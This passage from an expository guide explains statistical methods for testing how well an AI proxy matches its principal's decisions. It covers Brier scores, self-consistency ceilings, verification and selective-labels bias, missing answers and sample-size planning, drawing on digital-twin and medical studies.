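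A proxy doesn't always need to beat the rule. If 95% of her decisions are routine, one that only applies sensible defaults may be all she needs. But its 95% score wouldn't be a good reason to trust it with an unusual decision.

### Scoring stated confidence

An agreement rate treats a near-certain choice and a guess alike. Before anyone knows the principal's answer, the proxy can record the probability that its choice will match hers, and the tester can score that probability too. The Brier score counts a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, then averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result over all cases, so lower scores are better. A proxy that is 90% confident gets 0.01 for a match and 0.81 for a mismatch.

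Suppose three proxies each match the principal in 80 of 100 cases.

- The first states 80% every time and scores 0.16.
- The second states 99% every time and scores 0.196.
- The third states 98% in half the cases, of which it gets 49 right, and 62% in the other half, of which it gets 31 right. It scores 0.128.

The third is the most useful, because the principal can leave the first 50 decisions to it and ask to see the rest.

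The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of a match is *r* and the proxy states *f*, its expected score is

*r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*² = (*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term is zero when *f* equals *r*, so the proxy does best by stating what it actually expects. The second term remains however honest the proxy is, because it comes from the uncertainty left after the proxy has used everything it knows.

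What counts as a good Brier score depends on the task. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) uses a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. It compares scores only within a task, because the number of options and how often people choose each one affect which scores are achievable. A skill score accounts for this by measuring the proxy against a reference forecast. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the proxy's Brier score to the reference's. With the first proxy as the reference, the third has a skill score of 20% and the second has −23%.

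*FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on forecasting real events, shows why a skill score can be negative. In its example, a forecaster gives the Seattle Seahawks a 15% chance of winning the Super Bowl and the Kansas City Chiefs 55%, and Seattle wins. The forecaster named the winning team but still scores worse than someone who gave no forecast, because they put so much probability on Kansas City.

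People's stated confidence often varies too little to reflect differences in their accuracy. The stroke surrogates rated, from 0 to 10, how certain they were that they had chosen as the patient would. Their average rating was 8.4 for the first question, which 96% got right, and 7.5 for the last, which 49% got right. They were least certain about the question they found hardest, but a drop of less than one point is a weak sign that accuracy had halved.

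### Weighting errors by their cost

The two kinds of error in the stroke survey don't matter equally. On the question about the trial with fixed odds, 34 surrogates kept a patient out of a trial the patient wanted to join, and 18 enrolled a patient who didn't want to. Someone who considers enrolling an unwilling patient five times worse than excluding a willing one would give the surrogates a total penalty of 34 + 18 × 5 = 124. Always refusing the trial would give a penalty of only 43, one point for each patient who wanted to join.

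If missing a wanted trial counts five times as much as the opposite error, the surrogates' weighted error total is 34 × 5 + 18 = 188. Always refusing gives a total of 215, but always enrolling gives 157, even though most patients would have refused. When errors have different weights, the tester should therefore compare the proxy with the fixed answer that has the lowest total, rather than with the most common answer.

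Before she leaves, the principal can set a weight for mismatches on each kind of decision. The results in the random deferral example imply about 60 routine mismatches and 30 high-stakes ones over the month. If a high-stakes mismatch counts ten times as much as a routine one, the weighted total is 60 + 300 = 360. The high-stakes mismatches are a third of all mismatches but five sixths of that total.

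Whether the proxy should ask the principal depends on how confident it is and how bad a wrong decision would be compared with interrupting her. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as an interruption, the proxy should decide alone only when it is more than 90% sure. This rule works only if the proxy's confidence figures are accurate, which is another reason to score them.

The principal is unlikely to know whether a wrongly accepted speaking invitation is as bad as eight or 12 missed emails. It makes sense to choose two or three sets of weights in advance and report the result under each. If one proxy beats another under all of them, the exact weights don't matter for that comparison.

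### How often people repeat their own answers

The remaining problem is that the principal won't always give the same answer twice. Researchers have measured this inconsistency on a large scale while testing digital twins, AI systems that answer questions as a particular person would.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, with 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and purchases. The last round repeated a set of decision problems and shopping choices from two to four weeks earlier. The researchers gave a language model each person's other answers and asked it to predict the repeated ones. The model's predictions were 71.7% accurate. People's repeated answers, scored the same way against their earlier ones, were 81.7% accurate.

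The accuracy scores include partial credit for close answers on numerical scales. Answering 4 when the person had answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, for example, counted as 83% accurate. This is why random guessing scored as high as 59.2%. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins' accuracy was about 88% of the score for people's own consistency. But the twins covered only 56% of the distance from random guessing to that score.

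Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI simulation of each person. The original version of the paper reported a widely quoted 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this was 85% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. People reproduced only about 80% of their answers, so the simulations' raw agreement was below 70%.

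Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and report raw rates. Always giving the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and a simulation given only a person's demographic details is right 60.4% of the time. Adding the interview and the person's other survey answers raises this to 72.8%. People match their own answers 79.5% of the time. The richer simulations therefore close about two thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline and the retest rate, and nearly all of that gain comes from the interview and survey answers.

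That is encouraging for a proxy with years of its principal's correspondence. But the simulations did much worse on games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29 with the rich information and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average answer for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own error on a retest was 0.21. Spending a principal's money may be more like playing these games than answering the attitude survey.

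*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that detailed data about a person added almost nothing to the accuracy of that person's digital twin. Twins built from detailed personal data were 74.8% accurate and twins given only demographics were 74.6% accurate, compared with 62.9% for random answers.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, not much better than the original result. For each question, they also correlated the twins' answers with those of the people they modeled, to test whether the twins captured differences between individuals. Most of these correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

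The twins also tended to choose the textbook answer. One question gave a choice between a vaccine with a 5% risk of death and a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, across the five models for which Zhang and Ma give refusal rates. A similar proxy might make sensible decisions that its principal would not make.

### Why self-consistency is not a ceiling

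A proxy can predict the principal's answers more accurately than she repeats them, so her self-consistency does not set an upper limit on the proxy's score.

Suppose that in a case with two options she chooses the first with probability *p*, independently each time she is asked. She might accept an invitation on nine days out of ten and refuse it on the tenth, depending on her mood. Two of her answers match if both are acceptances or both are refusals, which happens with probability

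*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The best predictor doesn't imitate her moods. It always gives the answer she is more likely to choose, and is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). If *p* is at least one half, its advantage over her own repeated answer is

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

which is never negative. It is zero when she is certain or evenly divided, and largest at *p* = 0.75, where she repeats herself 62.5% of the time and the best predictor is right 75% of the time. The same holds with more than two options, because the chance of two matching answers can't exceed the probability of her likeliest answer.

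If *p* = 0.9 in every case, her self-consistency is 82% and the best possible agreement rate is 90%. A proxy could therefore score 88%, above her own consistency, without any fault in the test. If she is instead certain in 80% of cases and evenly divided in the other 20%, her self-consistency is 80% + 10% = 90%, and the best possible agreement rate is also 90%. Dividing agreement by self-consistency, as in the original Park result, would give the best possible proxy about 110% in the first situation and 100% in the second, although its agreement rate is 90% in both.

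Self-consistency does narrow down where the ceiling can be. For two-option cases with an average self-consistency of *C*, the best possible agreement rate lies between *C* and

[1 + √(2*C* − 1)] ÷ 2.

The ceiling on agreement is at its lower limit when the principal is either certain or evenly divided on each case, and at its upper limit when she is equally unsure about every case. If she repeats 80% of her answers, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. A proxy that matches her in 78% of cases could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 11 points below the ceiling.

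To find out which, the tester needs an estimate of *p* for individual cases. Asking her the same question ten times is tedious, and *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) warns that repetition can change people's answers through memory, reflection and fatigue. The researchers instead asked people to divide the plausibility of their answers among the options. The principal could do this too, by writing that she would accept the choir's guest with 70% probability. This takes one answer per case, but relies on her knowing how much her answers vary.

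The derivation also assumes that her two answers are independent. If she remembers the first and repeats it to be consistent, her self-consistency could be close to 100% even though the first answer depended partly on her mood, and no proxy could predict it that well. Conversely, some of what looks like chance may be predictable. If she refuses invitations after a bad night and the proxy has access to emails she sent at three that morning, it can do better than a predictor based only on her usual habits.

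### Separating noise from a change of mind

When the principal answers a case differently on her return, she may have wavered, or her wishes may have changed while she was away. Wavering limits how closely any proxy can match her answers. If her wishes changed, evaluators have to decide whether the proxy should have noticed and whether her later answer is the right one to score against.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how consistently people make moral choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' details and which patient appeared on the left to make the repeats harder to recognise. On average, people departed from their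 usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Their measure of stability is the share of times a person gave their dominant answer. This resembles max(*p*, 1 − *p*) rather than the chance of two answers matching, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the retest rates for digital twins. It also somewhat overstates stability when there are few repetitions, because the researchers identify the dominant answer after seeing the responses. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would appear 66% stable on average.

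Participants' choices showed signs of change over time as well as noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model of each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the relationship was weak. For the least stable people, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' details. They might have been getting tired or have worked out what they cared about, but their choices alone couldn't show which.

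To separate noise from change in the principal's wishes, the tester can compare how much the principal's answers vary over a few days with how much they vary over the whole absence. The principal answers the same set of cases twice before leaving, a few days apart, and again when she returns. Her sealed predictions can serve as one of the earlier sets of answers. Disagreement over a few days is mostly noise, and any additional disagreement over the month suggests that her wishes changed.

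This simple comparison fails if she also becomes more or less decided. Suppose she leans 70% towards an option when she leaves and 90% when she returns. Her answers on the short retest before leaving agree 58% of the time, while her answers from before and after her absence agree 66% of the time, so she seems to have become more consistent even though her wishes have changed.

A second short retest after her return solves this. Let *p* be the probability that she chooses the option when she leaves and *p*′ the probability when she returns. Answers from before and after agree with probability *pp*′ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*′), and some algebra shows that

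average of the two short retests − agreement across the absence = (*p* − *p*′)².

In this example, the principal agrees with herself 82% of the time on a short retest after her return. Averaging that with the 58% from the short retest before she left gives 70%, which is four points above the 66% agreement between her answers before and after the absence. The square root of that difference, 0.04, is 0.2, which matches the 20-point shift in her preference. Over many cases, the difference gives the average squared change in her preferences with the noise in her answers removed. She would have to answer each case four times, so she might do this for 20 cases and treat the result as a rough guide.

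If her wishes appear to have changed little over the month, her answers on return are a reasonable standard for the whole period. If they appear to have changed a lot, the tester should give more weight to the randomly deferred decisions, because she made those at about the same time as the proxy made its own. A proxy that declined an invitation on the second day should be scored against what she wanted that day.

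### How stable are preferences about the end of life?

Medicine has the longest record of people repeating their answers. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) observed in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that policies promoting advance directives implicitly assume that patients' choices stay the same even when their health changes.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients in total. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews found that preferences were mostly stable, but according to Murali and colleagues, those reviews relied on studies in which patients were asked only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each additional round of questions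 was associated with a rise of seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed their goals or preferences.

Murali and colleagues conclude that these preferences are highly dynamic, but their measure mixes noise with change. They count a patient as unstable after a single different answer, so the unstable share is bound to grow the more times patients are asked. A patient whose wishes never change but who gives the usual answer only 90% of the time has an 18% chance of counting as unstable when asked twice, and a 52% chance when asked seven times, the most in any of the studies. That is an increase of about seven percentage points per round, the same as the review found. The match is partly luck, since a different level of noise would give a different slope, but it shows that the pattern could appear without anyone changing their mind.

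Other findings in the review are harder to explain as noise. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. Random wavering wouldn't follow events and beliefs this way, so some of these patients had probably changed their minds.

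Stability also depends on what people are asked. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked three times how important various aims were to them. Of those with complete answers, 86% gave a stable rating to being comfortable, but only 61% to extending life.

Most principals are healthier than these patients and away for weeks rather than months, so their preferences may well change less. But some of their preferences are probably still more stable than others, as the patients' were when comfort was compared with extending life. A principal may never change her mind about meetings before nine but change it every week about visiting her brother. The tester should report her self-consistency and the proxy's agreement rate side by side for each kind of decision. If the proxy matches her in 65% of family decisions and she repeats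 only 65% of them herself, it may be doing about as well as anyone could. If it also matches her in only 65% of decisions about meeting times, where she is always consistent, it has failed to learn a simple rule.

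## Cases that go missing and how they bias the score

Blinding keeps the proxy's choice from influencing the principal's answer, but the cases she answers may still differ from the rest. If she is more or less likely to see hard decisions than easy ones, the agreement rate will be wrong even when all her answers are sound.

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when only some of the patients who take the index test also get the reference standard, and those patients aren't chosen at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes several ways it happens. A doctor can biopsy a spot that shows up on a scan, but has no spot to biopsy if the scan shows nothing. Some reference tests are too risky for patients who are probably healthy. In one prostate cancer study, 54 of the 145 men who should have had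 the reference test didn't have it, for unknown reasons.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy to those with abnormal scans, and a few of the others have one too.

| | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
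|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But four fifths of the people screened had normal scans, compared with only about a third of those who had a biopsy.

Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that the cancer rate found by biopsy in each row applies to everyone in that row. Cancer would then be present in 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 of the 400 with normal scans (one eighth). The scan therefore detects 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and its specificity rises to 91%.

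Sensitivity usually comes out too high and specificity too low, because doctors follow up positive results more often than negative ones. The error can be very large. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of a heart scan in which correcting for it reduced sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%.

The correction depends on the assumption that, among people with the same scan result, whether someone has a biopsy is unrelated to whether they have cancer. If the 40 people with normal scans had biopsies because they felt ill, their rate of one in eight is probably too high for the other 360. De Groot and colleagues point out that the data can't test this assumption, because the information needed to check it is missing.

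The tester can make the assumption true by choosing at random which negative results to check. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. In the prostate screening study they analyse, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, and that was because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg–Greenes formula nevertheless uses his result to represent the other 220.

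### Escalated and unescalated decisions

A proxy that can ask for help creates the same problem. Suppose it escalates 100 of the month's 1,000 decisions, and each time a separate program first records what it would have done. It would agree with the principal on 60% of those decisions and on 95% of the other 900. Its true agreement rate is

(60 + 855) ÷ 1,000 = 91.5%.

The escalated decisions are convenient to score because the principal has to answer them anyway, but scoring them alone gives 60%, which makes a good proxy look poor. Scoring only the decisions it didn't escalate gives 95%, which is too high. The proxy could raise that figure by escalating more of the cases it finds difficult, without getting any better at predicting her.

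Each figure is correct for its own group. She needs the 95% figure to judge how far to trust the decisions the proxy makes alone. Of all the month's decisions, 95.5% came out as she wished, because she made the 100 escalated ones herself. The 91.5% measures how well the proxy predicts her. Reporting any of these figures as if it were another is misleading.

Escalation is also a kind of diagnostic test for the proxy's own mistakes. In this example, the proxy would have made 85 mistakes without escalation, and it escalated 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 47%. A tester who looked only at escalated decisions would see only those 40 and might conclude that the proxy escalates every decision it would get wrong.

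To estimate how often the proxy matches the principal on the 900 unescalated decisions, the tester can draw 60 of them at random and get her blinded answers. Suppose the proxy matches her in 57 of those. The Begg–Greenes method scales that rate up to all 900 and adds the 60 matches among the 100 escalated decisions, which gives 60 + 900 × 57/60 = 915 matches in 1,000, the true figure in this example. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection is the same calculation.

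The estimate of sensitivity, the share of mistakes that the proxy escalates, is much less reliable because it depends on only three mismatches. With two mismatches, it would rise from 47% to 57%. With one it would be 73%, and with none, 100%. Each step would change the overall agreement rate by only 1.5 points.

Cronin and Vickers found this instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% in 435 women, of whom 122 had the reference test. The researchers found no missed cases, but a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. A principal therefore needs to check many more of the decisions her proxy made without asking her to learn whether it asks at the right times than she would to estimate its agreement rate.

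### When the decision determines what anyone can learn

Machine learning researchers study a closely related difficulty, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named and illustrated with bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Anyone comparing an algorithm with the judges therefore has outcomes only for the people the judges released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this difficulty to verification bias in medicine.

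De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the problem in terms of probabilities. Let *X* be the recorded facts about a case, *Y* the outcome, and *D* = 1 a decision that lets the researcher observe the outcome. The researcher wants P(*Y* | *X*), but the data give only P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1). The two can differ because judges also respond to things that aren't in the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

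The missing information is one-sided. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made very small loans and wanted to test an AI system on its past applications. The records showed whether borrowers repaid the loans that loan officers had approved but the system would have refused. There were no repayment records for applications that the officers had refused but the system would have approved, because those loans were never made.

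*The Selective Labels Problem* partly avoids this with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The algorithm starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and rejects the riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how often the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return to court. This method requires many judges who handle similar cases, but a proxy has only one principal.

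Missing cases can bias a proxy's score even when the principal answers blind. Suppose a proxy receives 200 invitations, accepts 50 and declines 150. The tester finds cases by looking through the calendar, which contains only the 50 accepted events. The principal, who doesn't know how the tester chose the cases, decides each from its case file and says she would have accepted 45. The proxy's agreement rate is 90% on these cases, but across all 200 it could be anywhere from 22.5%, if she would have accepted every invitation the proxy declined, to 97.5%, if she would have declined them all.

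A court can't release defendants at random to see what they do, but asking the principal about a random sample of the declined invitations takes only her time. Random deferral does this automatically because it selects cases regardless of what the proxy chose.

### Where each design loses cases

Sealed predictions don't cover the situations the principal didn't foresee or the high-stakes ones she gave the proxy instructions for. Both omissions probably make the score too high.

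Random deferral misses decisions that are too urgent to hold back, and may also miss confidential ones. If the principal is a head teacher, her school may forbid the program from sending a pupil's medical letter to her phone abroad. The proxy still has to answer the parents, and a reply that needs tact is probably harder to predict than a typical email.

Replaying the log tests only the cases the log contains. This is a serious weakness if the proxy writes the log itself, because its worst mistakes may leave no entry. For example, if it overlooks a letter from the principal's landlord, the effect is the same as if it had decided to ignore the letter, but the log shows no decision. Even a separate logging program will miss the letter if it starts recording only when the proxy acts. The tester should therefore build the list of cases from the mail server and the bank's records, then check which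 of them appear in the log.

A developer who tests a proxy on many people may also attract unusual volunteers, such as people with tidier calendars or more predictable habits than most. Pavlou and colleagues give a medical example of how much recruitment can matter. In a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn, emergency clinicians using ultrasound detected 70% of blood clots in the leg. Other studies, which didn't enrol patients in turn, reported 100%, possibly because they left out complex cases. A principal avoids this problem if she tests only her own proxy, but she should be cautious about relying on a developer's average instead.

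### Deferrals she never answers

Suppose the program sends the principal 100 randomly selected decisions. She answers 80, and the proxy matches 72 of those answers, or 90%. Nobody knows what she would have said about the other 20.

If the proxy would have been wrong in all 20, it matched her in 72 of the 100. If it would have been right in all 20, it matched her in 92. The agreement rate for the full sample is therefore between 72% and 92%. More generally, if she answers a share *r* of the sample and the proxy matches a share *m* of those answers, the limits are

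*rm* and *rm* + (1 − *r*).

The distance between the limits is 1 − *r*, the share she didn't answer. A larger sample doesn't reduce it. If the program sent her 1,000 decisions and she answered 800, the limits would still be 20 points apart. The limits also leave out sampling error, and allowing for it at both ends with the Wilson formula widens the original range to about 63% to 96%.

Medical researchers sometimes report such limits. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of appendicitis scans in which 63 of the 589 patients had no final diagnosis. The researchers calculated the scans' accuracy twice, first as if all 63 had appendicitis and then as if none did.

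The proxy is unlikely to have been wrong, or right, in all 20 cases, but how many it probably got right depends on why the principal didn't answer. If she was on a plane, the missing cases are probably much like the others. If she put off the difficult ones and never returned to them, the proxy probably did worse on them. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that researchers can't tell from the data alone why results are missing. The program should therefore give her a quick way to record a reason, such as "no time" or "can't decide".

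The best way to narrow the range is to get more answers. Suppose she comes home and decides 15 of the 20 missing cases from their files, still without knowing the proxy's choices, and the proxy matches her in nine. That makes 81 matches in 95 answers, so the limits become 81% and 86%. The proxy matches only 60% of the late answers, which suggests she had skipped harder cases.

However, the late answers aren't quite equivalent to the prompt ones, because she gave them with a month's hindsight. Treating them as equivalent can cause what medical researchers call differential verification bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for broken elbows in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result got only a follow-up phone call. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. When de Groot's group estimated what X-rays alone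 would have shown, the test's negative results were less reliable than reported and fell short of the 97% accuracy that doctors wanted. The tester should therefore report the prompt and late answers separately as well as together.

### What weighting can recover

If the principal never gives the late answers, the tester may still know something about the 20 missing cases. Suppose the sample contained 70 routine decisions and 30 about family. She answered 65 of the routine ones, with 62 matches, and 15 of the family ones, with ten matches. Family decisions are underrepresented among her answers, and the proxy is worse at them. Giving each kind its proper share of the sample produces

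(70 × 62/65 + 30 × 10/15) ÷ 100 = 87%.

This is a better estimate than 90% if the unanswered family decisions resemble the answered ones. Andrews and Oster explain in *Weighting for External Validity* (2017) that reweighting solves the problem when a sample differs from the population only in features the researcher has observed, but that the two often differ in other ways. The principal may have skipped the family messages that upset her, and nothing in the case files identifies those. If the proxy would have matched her in only five of the 15 she skipped, the agreement rate for the sample would be about 82%.

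The 87% therefore doesn't replace the limits of 72% and 92%, which require no assumption about the missing answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the conditions for estimating a single figure. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether an answer is missing must be unrelated to what the answer would have been, and every kind of case must have some chance of being answered. Urgent and confidential decisions that the program never defers fail the second condition, so weighting can't account for them.

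De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps by treating experts' decision as the correct answer for kinds of cases where experts nearly always decide the same way. They tried this with data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers chose which reports to investigate. For the other reports, the data did not show whether the county later removed the child from home. Where a worker was predicted to have less than a 5% chance of investigating, the researchers assumed that no removal would have followed.

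This made little difference with the real data, which included few such reports. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed reports, but tests on the investigated reports didn't reveal this. A high score on cases with known outcomes is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles the kinds of case whose outcomes are never observed.

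The method assumes that consistent experts are right, but hotline workers could all share a prejudice. This matters less for a principal, because the test concerns her own wishes. Suppose four of her 20 unanswered deferrals were requests to meet before nine, which she has always refused, and the proxy refused them too. Counting those four as matches raises the lower limit from 72% to 76%. The tester should count cases this way only under rules the principal wrote down before leaving, because otherwise it becomes an easy way to raise the score.

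### The counts to report

Day and colleagues show how to account for missing cases. The prostate study recruited 408 men, and 403 of them completed all three screening tests. Of those, 166 had a biopsy. Of the 237 who did not, 220 had tested negative on all three tests and 17 had a positive result but withdrew. These counts let a reader judge how each group's absence might affect the results. Medical guidelines ask for this kind of account, but Stahlmann and colleagues cite a review of acute care research in which only a third of diagnostic studies explained how they had handled missing and inconclusive results.

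For a proxy tested by random deferral, the account might look like this:

| Stage | Cases | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that arose | 1,040 | |
| Decisions in the log | 1,000 | 40 appeared only in mail and bank records |
| Decisions that could be selected | 900 | 80 were urgent and 20 confidential |
| Decisions selected | 100 | Random draw |
| Decisions answered blind | 80 | 20 had no answer |
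| Matches | 72 | 8 were mismatches |

The tester should give the same counts separately for escalated and unescalated decisions, and state the selection probabilities if they varied. De Groot and colleagues also recommend comparing the cases that have answers with those that don't, using whatever features are known for both. For the principal's decisions, these features could include the kind of decision, the amount of money involved and the proxy's stated confidence.

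These counts can be used to bound the effect of the missing cases. Leaving sampling error aside, the limits of 72% and 92% apply to the 900 decisions that could have been selected, which gives between 648 and 828 matches. The other 140 decisions could all have been mismatches or all matches, so the proxy decided as she wished in between 62% and 93% of cases over the whole month.

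## Choosing a design: cost, sample size and what the result certifies

A principal with only a few hours to spare has to decide which design to use and how many cases to answer. The table compares the three designs using figures from the earlier examples, with replayed decisions as the held-out cases.

| | Sealed predictions | Random deferral | Held-out cases (replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's time | 3 hours for 60 scenarios, which yield 12 scored decisions | Almost 8 hours for 95 decisions | 5 hours for 60 decisions |
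| Delay | None | Up to a day for each selected decision | None, but she answers up to a month late |
| Guidance withheld | Half of her answers | None, since the proxy can learn from each answer once it is scored | None, since she answers after the proxy has acted |
| Main selection risk | She seals only cases she foresaw | Urgent, confidential and unanswered decisions drop out | The log may omit decisions, and she may already know some results |
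| Claim a good score supports | In cases she foresaw, the proxy chose what she expected to want when she left | Over the decisions open to selection that month, the proxy matched her at about this average rate | The proxy matched a judgment she made independently from the same case files |

Each of these claims is narrower than "the proxy does what she wants". A sealed score measures how well the proxy matches the principal's views on the day she left, even if she felt differently three weeks later. A replay score measures agreement with her reading of the case files, which leave out anything she would have learned elsewhere. A deferral score applies to one month and one version of the proxy. If the developer replaces the underlying model in July, the June score applies only to the old version.

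None of the designs tests whether a decision was good, because a proxy's mistake counts as a match if the principal would have made it too. They also don't establish what she would want after reflection, because she spends about five minutes on each case and might answer differently after a night's sleep. She could spend an hour on each of five difficult cases, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate.

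### How many answers a margin of error requires

The tester can work backwards from the margin of error the principal will accept. For an agreement rate *p* estimated from *n* cases, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin *d* is 1.96 times that. Solving for *n* gives

*n*<sub>0</sub> = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

With *p* at 85% and *d* at 5 points, *n*<sub>0</sub> is 3.84 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196 cases.

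That figure assumes an unlimited supply of decisions. The log contains only 1,000, and each answer removes one of them from doubt. For a sample of *n* from *N* decisions, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), and the required number becomes

*n* = *N* × *n*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*N* − 1 + *n*<sub>0</sub>),

which is about 164. At five minutes each, the principal would need almost 14 hours. If she accepts a margin of 10 points, she needs only 47 cases and about four hours.

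The tester has to guess *p* in advance. If the true rate is 70% instead of 85%, a 5-point margin requires 245 cases. The formula also assumes that the program draws decisions one at a time. Drawing whole email threads would save the principal some reading, but decisions in the same thread tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where all four decisions in a thread match or none do, 164 decisions from 41 threads provide only as much information as 41 separate decisions, and the margin doubles to 10 points.

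This formula is adequate for planning but less reliable for reporting the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The usual correction for clustered questions was also unreliable in small samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The standard interval differs most from these when the proxy makes no mistakes. If the proxy matches the principal in 40 of 40 cases, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 91% to 100%.

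### What a clean record leaves open

When a test produces no mismatches, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* matches in a row is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. After 60 cases without a mismatch, the limit is 5%. Lowering it to 1% would require the principal to answer 300 cases, also without a mismatch.

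Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't show a drug is safe. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In a proxy's test, a loose standard for matching could produce a record with no errors by counting near misses as matches.

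The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the limit then depends on the size of the subgroup. Suppose the principal answers 40 of her 100 high-stakes decisions and finds no mismatches. The rule gives a limit of 7.5%. An exact calculation for a list of 100 allows up to five mismatches, all among the 60 she didn't check.

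A random sample is also a poor way to catch any particular mistake. If the proxy makes one harmful decision during the month and the program selects 5% of decisions, there is a 95% chance that the sample misses it. With *k* harmful decisions, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. The proxy would have to make 14 harmful decisions before the sample was more likely than not to include one, and 59 before the chance reached 95%. The sample can only estimate how often the proxy's choices differ from the principal's, so to prevent a disastrous payment she needs a spending limit or a rule that the proxy must ask her first.

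### Checking the score too often

Suppose the principal checks the deferral score every evening for 30 days and plans to end the test as soon as it differs significantly from the 85% the developer promised. If the proxy is exactly as good as promised, a single significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing up to 30 times raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

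*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the chance of at least one false alarm in a trial of two equally good treatments at 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* explains that a significant result is inevitable if the tests continue indefinitely.

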